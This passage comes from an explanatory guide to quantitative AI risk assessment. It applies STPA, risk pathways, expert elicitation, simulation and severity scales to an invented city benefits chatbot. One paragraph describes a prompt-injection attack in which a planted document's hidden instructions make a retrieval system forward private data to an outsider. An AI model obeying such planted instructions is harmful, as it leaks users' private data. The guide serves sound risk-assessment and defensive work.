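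An STPA analyst first lists the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them and the constraints that would rule those hazards out. The second step is a diagram of who controls what, and what feedback each controller receives. The analyst then considers four ways in which each control action could be unsafe, and finally works out how each one might happen. If the action is "a caseworker corrects a wrong answer", the four ways are:

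- The caseworker sends no correction.
- The caseworker "corrects" an answer that was right.
- The correction arrives after the deadline for claiming.
- The caseworker stops too soon, correcting one resident but not the twenty others who received the same answer.

The last of these is easy to miss without the prompt, and it would be cheap to fix.

Constraints are the hardest part of the analysis to apply to language models. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software built on machine learning, gives the example of a constraint that a system must not produce faulty information, or must warn the user if it does. A language model can be wrong and confident at the same time, so it can't guarantee either. The city can instead write constraints for things it controls, such as "every reply about eligibility includes a way to reach a caseworker", which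 ordinary software can enforce.

The other obstacle is the amount of work STPA takes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* calls it labour-intensive and says engineers use it mainly in fields such as aviation, where lives are at stake. A benefits office could reasonably apply the four prompts to its two or three most important control actions and skip the rest of the procedure.

### How a harm grows and spreads

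The methods so far mostly trace one failure to one outcome. Wisakanto and colleagues also want analysts to record how a harm grows along a risk pathway, which they divide into six elements. The last column of this table is invented.

| Element | Meaning | Benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Source aspect | A capability, area of knowledge or form of access that could start the trouble | It answers eligibility questions in fluent, confident language |
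| Hazard next to the source | The first danger that follows | It tells an eligible resident that they don't qualify |
| Intermediate steps | The states the risk passes through | The resident believes it; no caseworker objects |
| Propagation operators | The mechanisms that carry, change or enlarge the risk between steps | One outdated page misleads everyone with a similar income |
| Hazard next to the harm | The last point before the damage | The deadline passes without a claim |
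| Terminal aspect | The part of life or society that suffers | The household's income |

Wisakanto and colleagues illustrate the elements with an attack on a system that, like the benefits assistant, retrieves documents. Someone plants a document with hidden instructions, and when the system retrieves it, the system forwards private data to an outsider. The invented assistant has no tool for sending anything, so the same attack would only produce false answers. If the city let it send emails, the attack would also leak private data.

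Propagation operators are the most distinctive element. Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 and link several of them in a healthcare example, where a diagnostic system is slightly biased against one group of patients. The harm builds up with mass use, spreads as other hospitals adopt similar models, and becomes harder to reverse as medical practice comes to rely on the systems. The same three mechanisms could affect a benefits office.

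Repeated use turns a small chance of harm into a much larger one. The hypothetical faulty update that gives every user the wrong deadline has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any month, so the chance of it happening at least once in five years is about 6%.

**Shared models** undermine second opinions. A resident who doubts the assistant may ask a general chatbot or an advice charity's own tool. If either runs on the same model or copies the city's pages, it may repeat the mistake, and the resident will take the agreement as confirmation. The same thing happens if phone clerks start using the assistant to look up answers.

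**Institutional reliance** removes safeguards over time. The hypothetical city has promised to keep its phone line's hours during the 12-month trial. If calls fall and the city later cuts the clerks, the event tree can no longer include the phone line as a safeguard, and the city also loses the people who knew the rules well enough to notice an error.

There is little evidence yet that working through these operators improves an analysis. When Wisakanto and colleagues published the framework, its workbook was an early version in initial user testing. For a small team, the three questions about repetition, shared models and reliance are probably more useful than the complete list.

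### How long a pathway should be

A longer pathway contains more guesses, even though it looks more thorough. Jackson and colleagues report that participants in a workshop of 22 experts doubted whether detailed models are justified when data are sparse, because the detail can create a false sense of accuracy. A longer pathway also has more possible links between steps, since five uncertain quantities form 10 pairs that might influence each other and ten form 45. Most current models assume that the quantities are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified.

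Three steps are enough when the harm falls on the person who reads the answer, happens soon after they read it, and could be stopped by the same few people. Most wrong answers about benefits are like this. An analyst should add a step only if it offers a new place for a safeguard or if different evidence applies to it. "The resident reads the reply" and "the resident believes the reply" can be one step, since the city would do nothing different if they were separate.

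A long pathway is worth drawing when the harm passes through other people or organisations, or when the outcome would be severe. If an assistant repeats a false rule about benefits and visas, for example, migrant families may stop claiming, the rule may spread by word of mouth to people who never used the assistant, and charities may not hear about it for months. A three-step pathway would leave out most of the people harmed, as well as the charities, which are the most likely to raise the alarm.

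### Scenarios written by language models

A team that runs out of ideas can ask a language model for more. In the ExploreGen study by Herdel and colleagues, GPT-4 listed 138 uses of facial recognition and marked 8 of them as unlikely, such as detecting plant diseases. Practitioners judged the other 130 realistic by majority vote. The researchers also searched three million research papers and found no mention of 16 of the 138 uses.

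The list missed only three uses from the researchers' literature review. One was smart glasses that display the names and social media activity of people the wearer looks at. Herdel and colleagues warn that a model's safety training may make it leave out risky uses, though they don't establish that this caused the omission. They also counted matches generously, so the list's high coverage of the literature doesn't mean it covered each use in every setting.

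The model also sorted the uses into the AI Act's risk levels, and compliance experts agreed with 94.5% of its labels. That figure is somewhat suspect because the experts saw the model's label and reasoning before giving their own view, and because they agreed only moderately with one another. Herdel and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have defaulted to the model's label. A benefits team that reads a model's scenarios before writing its own could be swayed in the same way.

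Other tools start from real incidents. *Farsight* (2024) finds incident reports related to the application a developer is building and suggests uses, affected people and harms for the developer to edit. Its evaluation gathered 895 different harms from 42 participants, who either wrote them or selected them from the tool's suggestions. The raters who scored each harm could differ widely. For a possible leak of other users' emails, three raters gave likelihood scores of 3, 1 and 2 on a four-point scale.

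Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, trained a system to rank 2,034 past incidents by their relevance to a new product. The system then writes a scenario of how something similar could happen with that product. It originally compared incidents and products on eight features, including the technology, the industry and the type of user. The researchers added 13 more based on feedback from 21 people familiar with AI who tried the system. The additions include vulnerable groups and existing safeguards, both of which anyone drawing a pathway for a benefits office would need to consider.

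A language model judged the recommendations against a generic alternative, and people checked a sample of its judgments. It preferred the original system's recommendations 86.2% of the time and the expanded version's 91.4% of the time. GPT-4o had supplied the relevance scores used in training, and feedback from the 21 participants shaped the expanded system and the criteria for judging it. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of whether the scenarios would match the harms a product went on to cause.

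Jackson and colleagues raise the problem of shared blind spots when language models stand in for experts, since the model making the estimate is the same kind of system as the one being assessed. If the assistant misunderstands how a lodger's rent counts as income, a similar model asked to list the assistant's likely mistakes may misunderstand it too. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4 and will write fuller lists, but those lists can still omit the same mistake.

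Models can also do much of the clerical work. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy when tested on analyses built by engineers and researchers. But agreement with an existing analysis doesn't show that a model would find what the engineers missed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied STPA to an AI-assisted analysis tool and identified hazards such as instructions that change between runs and reports issued with unresolved errors.

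It is safest for people to write their own pathways first and then ask a model for additions. Members of the public are a useful check on both. In *Particip-AI* (2024), a survey about future uses of AI, participants most often expected social and psychological harm from misuse or unintended effects (35.3%) and economic harm from poor performance (33.6%). A list for the benefits assistant that contains only lost payments would leave out the social and psychological harms. The team should also delete any probabilities the model offers. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) found that language models writing engineering documents gave convincing numerical estimates that they had no means of working out.

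### The pathways nobody draws

However the team finds its pathways, it will analyse only some of those that exist. Participants in the workshop suggested that many current methods therefore give a lower bound on risk. The reason is simple addition:

total harm = harm from the pathways analysed + harm from all the others

The second term can't be negative, so the total is at least as large as the first term. If the invented city draws six pathways and correctly estimates that together they cause residents to lose 130 claims a year, the true number is 130 or more.

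The pathways must not overlap, or the city will count some claims twice and the sum may be too high. The bound also applies only to the total harm the assistant causes, not to the net increase over the baseline, which could be below 130 once the city subtracts the claims the assistant rescues.

Jackson and colleagues consider a lower bound useful for finding the main pathways and comparing safeguards, but poorly suited to showing that a system is safe or that its risk falls below a threshold. The city can use its estimate of at least 130 lost claims to choose between a better search and more caseworkers, but not to tell the council that residents will lose only 130.

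The city can use its own files to roughly estimate how many cases its six pathways miss. Suppose it reviews 40 past cases in which an eligible person lost a claim after contacting the office, and 30 of them fit one of the pathways. If the assistant's cases were similar, the pathways would cover about three quarters of the total, which would raise the estimate from 130 to about 173 (130 ÷ 0.75). The old cases involve clerks rather than a chatbot, so this adjustment is rough and probably too small, but it is better than assuming the pathways cover every case.

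Another response is to put some safeguards late in the sequence. A rule that lets residents claim after the deadline if the assistant misinformed them protects them whatever caused the error, including causes the team didn't foresee, whereas a better search engine helps only with errors that come from the search.

### The benefits assistant's main pathway

The pathway that matters most for the invented city has three steps between a resident's question and the loss:

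**wrong answer → reliance → no correction → lost benefit**

It applies only to residents who qualify and haven't yet claimed. The city's provisional value of 100 lost claims a year covers the whole chain, before anyone has estimated each step. Everything in the table is invented.

| Step | Where a safeguard could break the chain | How that safeguard could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant says that an eligible person does not qualify | A named person updates the pages; the instructions forbid verdicts and refer the resident to a caseworker | The page is out of date; the model departs from its instructions |
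| The person relies on the answer and doesn't apply | Software adds the claim form and the phone number to every reply about eligibility | The person trusts the answer and ignores both, or can't read the English form |
| Nobody corrects the answer before the deadline | Caseworkers reread all "you don't qualify" conversations, about 77 a week, and contact anyone misinformed | The caseworker accepts the wrong answer, or has no way to reach the person |

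The table deliberately omits ready-made content filters. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collected publicly reported failures of AI systems that talk to people and found that misinformation was the most common hazard. It also tested whether current filters and moderation systems would have prevented the incidents, and found a significant gap. A filter that looks for abuse would not flag a polite but false sentence about an income limit.

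Rereading the assistant's answers is a limited safeguard. The Los Angeles experiment with food stamp questions suggests that a caseworker who reads a wrong answer first may come to agree with it. Even a caseworker who spots the mistake can't contact the resident, because residents use the chatbot without logging in or leaving their names. Before launch, the city would have to make the assistant offer a call back and ask for a phone number whenever it suggests that someone doesn't qualify.

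## Estimating likelihood without deployment data

The invented city's main pathway leads from a wrong answer, through reliance and a missed correction, to a lost benefit. An analyst can turn it into a number by estimating how many conversations there will be and how likely each step is:

expected harms = exposure × P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2)

P stands for probability, and each probability after the first is conditional on the steps before it. For the benefits assistant, the second probability is the chance that residents rely on an answer when it is wrong. This could be lower than the chance that they rely on any answer, because some mistakes look odd enough to make people suspicious.

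Every figure in this table is invented.

| Input | Best guess | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in a year | 100,000 | Held fixed | The trial plan |
| The answer is wrong in a way that could cost an eligible person a benefit | 2% | 0.5% to 8% | The provider's tests on general questions, doubled for local rules |
| The person relies on it | 40% | 25% to 64% | A panel of five |
| Nobody corrects it in time | 50% | 31% to 80% | The same panel; nobody has tried the call-back offer yet |

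100,000 × 0.02 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 400 people a year

The calculation assumes that each lost claim belongs to a different person. It also counts more kinds of wrong answer than the pathway did, including false deadlines, missing documents and false "you don't qualify" answers. Caseworkers reread only the conversations with a "you don't qualify" answer, which is one reason the panel expected half the errors to go uncorrected.

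The new estimate is four times the city's provisional value of 100, which was a single guess about the whole chain. The assistant therefore compares much less favourably with the phone line. The clerks would lose 28 claims among the 70,000 conversations that replace a call, so to break even the assistant has to save 372 claims among the other 30,000. That is about 1 in 80, compared with 1 in 400 under the old value.

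Estimating each step may not be better than guessing the total. A reader commenting on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about one such method, suspected that experts would do better if asked directly about the final outcome. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains that small steps are easier to estimate and show where a safeguard would help. But a list of steps leaves out routes to harm that an expert judging the outcome might have allowed for, and each expert may picture a different mechanism. The pathway here is short enough for the city to do both. It adopts 400 because anyone can challenge the three percentages separately, while nobody wrote down a reason for the 100.

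### Where the numbers come from

The best starting point is usually the record of a similar service, but published figures often measure something slightly different from what the analyst needs. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* when they looked up the cost of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Recent figures for the average payment ranged from about $550,000 to $2.73 million, depending on which security company published them. Estimates of the share of victims who pay ranged from about 30% to at least 56%. One survey had asked companies about their most significant attack, which may have raised its figures. A city that uses another city's error rate should likewise check whether that rate covers all answers or only those that drew a complaint.

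Incident databases show that a harm can happen, but they rarely record how often the systems were used. Three reports of chatbots misinforming tenants might come from a thousand conversations or from ten million. Murray, Barrett and colleagues judge reports of AI incidents too scarce for robust statistics, and add that old incidents may be of little use for assessing new models. Their cyber study also found records of ordinary attacks limited, because attackers publish very little and usually only about their successes.

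Tests of the model in other settings are more plentiful, but Bean and colleagues' medical experiment showed that their results can differ greatly from those with real users. Many tests also ask each question only once, although the model may answer differently the next time. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management of Large Language Models*, propose running the same prompt many times in fresh sessions, grouping answers that mean the same thing and counting each group. They then reword the prompt, add details about the user or describe a more stressful situation, and measure how much the mix of answers changes. If the analyst can estimate the loss from each kind of answer, multiplying each loss by that answer's share and adding the results gives an expected loss.

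Suppose the invented city asks one housing question 500 times and gets a harmful answer 10 times. Its estimated rate of harmful answers is 2% for that wording and that version of the model. If it got no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, 100,000 such conversations would produce 600 harmful answers. Garcia-Lorite and Merino warn that rare outcomes may never appear in such a sample.

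Experts can estimate the likelihood of any step, even one with no data, but nothing outside their own judgement constrains the estimate. Touzet and colleagues mention that people tend to overrate events that come easily to mind, such as a recent failure in the news. A panel that met the week after a chatbot scandal would probably give higher estimates than if it had met a month earlier.

### From a small test to rare failures

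A test of 1,000 questions will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 50,000 conversations, yet the assistant would be expected to produce it twice in its first year. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a method for estimating how likely such failures are from near misses. Because a model's replies vary, a question that gets a safe reply once may have a small chance of getting an unsafe one the next time. The researchers call this chance the question's elicitation probability. They measured it by sampling many replies to the same question or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful text.

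Most of the danger comes from the few questions with the highest probabilities, so the method uses only those. It converts each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

log(share of questions that score at least ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

Extending the line to a share of 1 in 100,000 gives a forecast for the worst question among 100,000.

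In an invented example, the city tests the benefits assistant on 1,000 questions to see whether it ever tells someone to hide a new job from the benefits office. The tenth-worst question has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting that reply (10⁻⁶), and the worst has a 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent therefore falls by a third, from 6 to 4, between the top 1% of questions and the top 0.1%. The method assumes that it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions. The worst of 10,000 questions would then have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 60.

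A deployment can also be risky without any single bad question. The chance that at least one of *n* conversations goes wrong is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

If each of 100,000 conversations had a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the reply, there would be a 63% chance of it appearing at least once in the city.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 2024 versions of Claude. When they used 900 test queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% did. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, which implies that the forecasts outside the factor of ten missed by more than a thousandfold on average. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72%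 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions.

Jones and colleagues studied only cases where the test questions and the real ones come from the same source, so their results may not apply when the sources differ. Staff at a benefits office who write 1,000 test questions will not write them the way residents do. The method is also unnecessary for the city's main pathway, since an error rate of 2% will show up in a small test. It would be more useful for rare, serious failures, such as a reply that helps a violent man find his former partner.

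### Asking experts in a structured way

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' numerical judgements. Murray, Barrett and colleagues use the IDEA protocol, named after its four stages:

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the background material and makes an estimate alone. The expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies between the two.
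2. **Discuss.** The group compares estimates and reasons, with a facilitator who asks about the differences.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert gives a second, private set of answers. Nobody has to agree with the group.
4. **Aggregate.** The analyst combines the second set.

The best guess and the two ends of the range make up a three-point estimate. The percentage is included because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. One expert may give a 60% range and another a 90% range, and the analyst needs to know these percentages to put both ranges on the same scale.

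The invented city asked five people, "Of 100 eligible residents who get an answer that could wrongly cost them a benefit, how many would act on it?" Their best guesses were at first 15, 30, 35, 60 and 70. In the discussion that followed, a charity adviser said that clients bring in screenshots of chatbot answers and treat them as official letters. A phone clerk pointed out that people who are desperate for money usually ring anyway. After the discussion, the guesses were 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50, which average 40.

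Recruiting experts is harder than following the stages. For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 estimates for a single scenario, with a range and a reason for every estimate. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the starting value, apparently having overlooked that value, and another gave identical answers for tasks of very different difficulty. The experts also differed in how well the width of their ranges matched the distance between their estimates and the group's average.

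One way to test whether expert reviewers catch mistakes is to plant some. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues sent an expert reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. This was one person on one occasion, but a city could run the same test on its own panel in an afternoon.

Experts can also estimate how much a change would matter. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* similarly reports that expected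 yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, and stresses the uncertainty from a small sample. The ratio between two answers is probably more reliable than either answer alone, because someone who is too pessimistic in one is likely to be too pessimistic in the other. The benefits office could use the same approach to estimate how much reliance would fall if the assistant linked to a claim form in the resident's own language.

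### Combining the ranges

The simplest way to get a range for the whole pathway is to multiply all the low values together, then all the high ones. For the invented assistant, this gives a range of about 39 to 4,096 people a year. If each of the three inputs has a 5% chance of exceeding its high value, and the inputs are independent, all three will exceed their high values only once in 8,000 cases. A city that planned for 4,096 people would therefore be planning for close to the worst case.

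Monte Carlo simulation gives a more useful range. A computer draws a random value for each input, with values near the best guess coming up most often, and multiplies them. It repeats this many thousands of times and sorts the results. Three draws might look like this (invented):

| Wrong answer | Reliance | Uncorrected | Lost claims a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 47% | 38% | 196 |
| 4.6% | 35% | 61% | 982 |
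| 2.3% | 29% | 55% | 367 |

The analyst has to choose a probability distribution for each range. For the invented city, the analyst treats each range as the 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, which suits estimates that could be off by a multiple in either direction. If the three inputs are independent, 90% of the simulated results fall between about 85 and 1,850.

With these shapes, a calculator is enough to combine the ranges. The ends of the first range are its best guess divided and multiplied by 4. For the other two ranges, the factor is about 1.6. Taking the logarithms of 4, 1.6 and 1.6, squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root gives the logarithm of 4.65. Dividing and multiplying 400 by 4.65 gives the two ends of the combined range.

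Half the simulated results are below 400, but the average of all of them is about 620, because the bad years are further above 400 than the good years are below it. "Expected" in the formula strictly means this average. A city should quote 400 when describing a typical year and use 620 when setting aside money for compensation.

A lognormal curve can also produce impossible values, and about 1 draw in 130 for the last step is above 100%. Murray, Barrett and colleagues avoid this by using beta distributions, which stay between 0 and 1. For quantities with no natural ceiling, they use a related curve called PERT, whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the city thought traffic could range from 60,000 to 200,000 conversations, with 100,000 the most likely, the PERT average would be 110,000. These figures are also invented.

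An analyst who doesn't want to give such precise figures can use the order-of-magnitude bands that Wisakanto and colleagues propose. Touzet and colleagues describe the scale as having nine likelihood levels. The assistant's estimate of 400 in 100,000 would fall in a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, as would about three quarters of the simulated results. A small office could skip the simulation and record the band, as long as its decision would be the same at 200 in 100,000 as at 800 in 100,000.

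### When the steps depend on one another

Multiplying average rates gives the wrong answer if things are more likely to go wrong for the same people at every step. Suppose conversations in languages other than English are more likely to go wrong at each step, while the averages stay the same as before. All the figures are invented.

| | English | Other languages | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 85,000 | 15,000 | |
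| Wrong answer | 1.4% | 5.4% | 2% |
| Reliance | 34% | 74% | 40% |
| Uncorrected | 44% | 84% | 50% |
| Lost claims a year | about 180 | about 500 | |

Multiplying the averages gives 400 lost claims, but adding up the two groups gives about 680. The formula still works with the right conditional rates. People who ask in other languages have 15% of the conversations but get about 40% of the wrong answers, and they are more likely to rely on what they read. Reliance given a wrong answer is therefore 50%, and 68% of the wrong answers people rely on go uncorrected. The city asked its panel about people who had received wrong answers, so its 40% estimate for reliance is meant to be the conditional rate, but the panellists may still have pictured an English speaker.

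Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose a resident who checks the source page and a caseworker who rereads the conversation each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 1% of errors get past both. But if the page is out of date, both may miss the same error, and the true figure could be close to 10%. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an attacker who will change the next phishing email after the first 100 fail. Treating every attempt as an identical coin toss underestimates the chance that one eventually succeeds.

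A Bayesian network represents these connections as a diagram. Each circle stands for an event or a condition, and each arrow shows that one affects another. Each circle has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the circles that point to it. For the assistant, a circle for "language of the conversation" would have arrows to all three steps. Analysts can also use the network to work backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. In the invented example, a lost claim has a 74% chance of having started in a language other than English, although only 15% of conversations do. They can update the whole network when a test result arrives.

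Each yes-or-no cause doubles the number of probabilities a circle needs, from 8 with three causes to 1,024 with ten. Jackson and colleagues list the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts as one of the method's main limits. Touzet and colleagues add that the arrows are a strong assumption that is hard to check. A benefits office would do better to split its estimate by one or two groups, as in the table, than to build a large network and fill it with guesses.

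The analyst's uncertainties about the inputs can also be linked. If the benefit rules are harder than expected, the assistant will make more mistakes and caseworkers will notice fewer of them. In the extreme case, where all three inputs are high together or low together, the 90% range for the invented city widens back to 39 to 4,096, so the range of 85 to 1,850 is probably too narrow. SaferAI's simulations partly account for this by drawing all the inputs from one expert at a time, which keeps a pessimist's high estimates together.

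### SaferAI's method and its results for cyberattacks

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has combined most of these tools into one method. Murray, Barrett and colleagues set out its six steps:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk, by type of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each one into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage per success.
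3. Estimate all of these without AI, as a baseline.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, usually tasks from a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each estimate would change if attackers had a system able to solve a task of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The cyber study applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states. In one, criminal groups attack small and medium-sized businesses with ransomware. The baseline estimate was about $102 million in damage a year, assuming 10 groups that each launch 200 attacks, with a 6.4% chance of success and $0.8 million in damage per success. The simulation for attackers using the best AI of October 2025 gave a 90% range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a roughly 200-fold spread. With AI able to solve every task in the two benchmarks, the range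 rose to between $30 million and $2.9 billion.

In seven of the nine scenarios, attackers with the AI of the time caused more expected damage than attackers without it. In some of these, AI mainly brought in more attackers, while in others it raised their chance of success or the damage they did.

Expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by top-level states and ransomware against large companies. One reason given was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues also noticed that the estimates with AI had narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. Cutting off a long upper tail lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. Anyone comparing a new system with an old one should therefore check that both ranges were set by the same rules. Otherwise, the new system may look safer only because someone allowed less room for high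 values.

Benchmark results are also only loosely linked to damage. The study used a set of security puzzles, some about cryptography, as its indicator for the size of ransom payments, though it acknowledges that the two are probably not closely related. It recommends using the results to compare and rank risks, not basing decisions on the exact figures. AI systems have improved a great deal since October 2025, so its results for "current" AI are already out of date. The method was built to analyze attacks, but a benefits office can use steps 2, 3 and 6 almost unchanged by substituting conversations for attacks.

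### Language models as stand-in experts

The cyber study needed thousands of estimates, far more than nine volunteers could supply, so the human panel worked on only one scenario, ransomware against smaller businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates for the other scenarios by playing five security specialists with different backgrounds.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues compared the simulated experts' estimates for the ransomware scenario with those of the human experts. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The gaps multiplied along the pathway, so the human panel's estimate of how much AI increased total risk could be more than ten times larger. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans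 did, perhaps because five characters simulated by one model are less varied than five people. They sometimes predicted less damage from a more capable AI system, which makes little sense when the stronger system can do everything the weaker one can.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) is more encouraging. It ran panels of language models through a structured elicitation on three benchmarks and three earlier expert studies, and found their estimates accurate, well calibrated and responsive to evidence. Agreement with a published study is weaker evidence if the model could have read the study in training. The benchmarks are better evidence, but they don't test questions whose answers are still unknown, such as a city's question about its own residents.

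Neither result settles whether a benefits office should use such a panel. Today's models are stronger than the one in the cyber study, and asking them costs almost nothing. The main danger is that the models' estimates are narrowly spread, so an analyst could mistake five similar answers for strong evidence. The safest use is to have a model criticise the human panel's reasons before the second round. The humans should still set the width of the range, especially for quantities with no upper limit.

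### Whether such numbers should guide decisions

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that some forecasts look more scientific than they are. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with data on similar events, a reliable theory or a good track record. They find no similar events and no such theory for human extinction caused by AI, which leaves personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and a quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%.

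Track records can't settle the disagreement, because scores barely penalize forecasters who overestimate rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never forecasts below 1%. With a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher.

Molly Hickman, of the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that putting probabilities on such events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. Murray, Barrett and colleagues defend numbers on more practical grounds. If a report predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the damage stays flat, people know to look for the faulty assumption, whereas nobody can disprove a report that says only that damage will increase "significantly". Published estimates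 also let two experts who disagree about a total find the step where they differ. The first estimate may still be inaccurate, and Touzet and colleagues warn that people give numbers too much weight even when their basis is doubtful.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) takes a middle position that separates randomness from ignorance. Probability handles randomness well, but a single figure can hide how little anyone knows. Lohn suggests also reporting *belief*, the share supported by evidence, and *plausibility*, the share that the evidence doesn't rule out. Suppose the invented city has checked 120 of its 240 pages of benefit rules and found mistakes on 6. The belief that a page picked at random is wrong is 6 in 240, or 2.5%. The plausibility is 126 in 240, or 52.5%, because the 120 unchecked pages could all be wrong. If staff chose the 120 pages at random, the 5% error rate they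 found is a good estimate for all 240. If they checked the easy pages first, the range from 2.5% to 52.5% better describes what they know.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their objection to extinction and public policy, and accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. A city is a public body, but errors in its chatbot are much easier to study than extinction because similar services exist for comparison and evidence arrives quickly. If staff check 500 random conversations in the first month, they should find about 10 wrong answers if the 2% guess is right and about 40 if the true rate is 8%.

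The objection is much stronger for the faulty update that gives every user the wrong deadline. The city's invented estimate was 1 in 1,000 in any month, or one such update every 83 years on average. No trial will show whether the true figure is ten times higher. The city can rely less on this estimate by having the provider release each update to a tenth of users first, so that a bad one reaches about 1,000 people a month instead of 10,000.

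## Rating severity and ranking the risks

The estimate of 400 lost claims a year covers how often the invented city's main harm would happen, but not how serious it would be. To rank that harm against a leaked passport number or a violent man finding his former partner, the analyst has to rate the severity of each on a common scale and then combine that rating with the harm's likelihood.

### Scales for harms that differ in kind

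Human rights assessors rate severity without converting every harm into money. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) are non-binding standards for states and companies. Their commentary, which Shift's *Pillar 2* reproduces, defines severity by scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and "irremediable character" (whether anyone can put it right). A training exercise from the US National Academies divides each of these into three levels. Trainees use them to assess a language model bought by a media company for its journalists, but the levels work equally well for a benefits office.

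| Measure | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level | A lost $600 benefit (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Indirect, or minimal to moderate | Direct or serious | Lasting | Middle |
| Scope | A minority of the relevant population | Over half | A significant part or all of it | Lowest: 400 of 25,000 users |
| Remediability | A remedy could restore people's position | A remedy rarely could | No remedy could | Lowest, if the city accepts late claims |

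Scope is the weakest of the three measures because it is the share of a group affected, not the number of people. A mistake that misled all 12 of the city's advice charities would get the highest level, while one that made 400 households lose a benefit gets the lowest. The analyst should write the number of people affected beside the level.

How far a harm can be remedied depends partly on the city. If the city pays late claims in full, a family that discovers the error in March gets the whole $600. But if the family has lost its home by then, the payment won't get the home back. One harm can therefore need two entries. The first might record that 400 households each lose $600, and the second that 8 of them are evicted as a result (also an invented figure).

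Wisakanto and colleagues instead place every kind of harm on one scale with six levels. Each level has thresholds for deaths, financial losses, job losses and several other kinds of damage.

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
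| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The first three levels of the scale equate one death with $10 million. At that rate, level 4 would start at $400 billion, so the listed $40 billion is probably a mistake. The job-loss thresholds contain a clearer mistake, since level 4 starts at 12 million people out of work for a year and level 5 starts at 15,000. Anyone copying the scale should correct both.

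The benefits assistant's four hundred lost claims come to $240,000, about a fortieth of what level 1 on this scale requires. Even the hypothetical faulty update that costs residents $6 million would fall short of level 1, though a death would reach it. The scale suits a company assessing a powerful general-purpose model. A city can keep the idea and lower the thresholds. For example, level 1 could start at $1,000, with each level starting at ten times the one before, and level 5 could cover $10 million or a death. On this invented scale, the lost claims are level 3 and the faulty update is level 4.

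Rating a death and a $10 million loss as equally severe is a moral judgement, and so is deciding how many evictions should get the same rating. The city should record these equivalences and who chose them, and ask residents about them in the interviews it is already planning.

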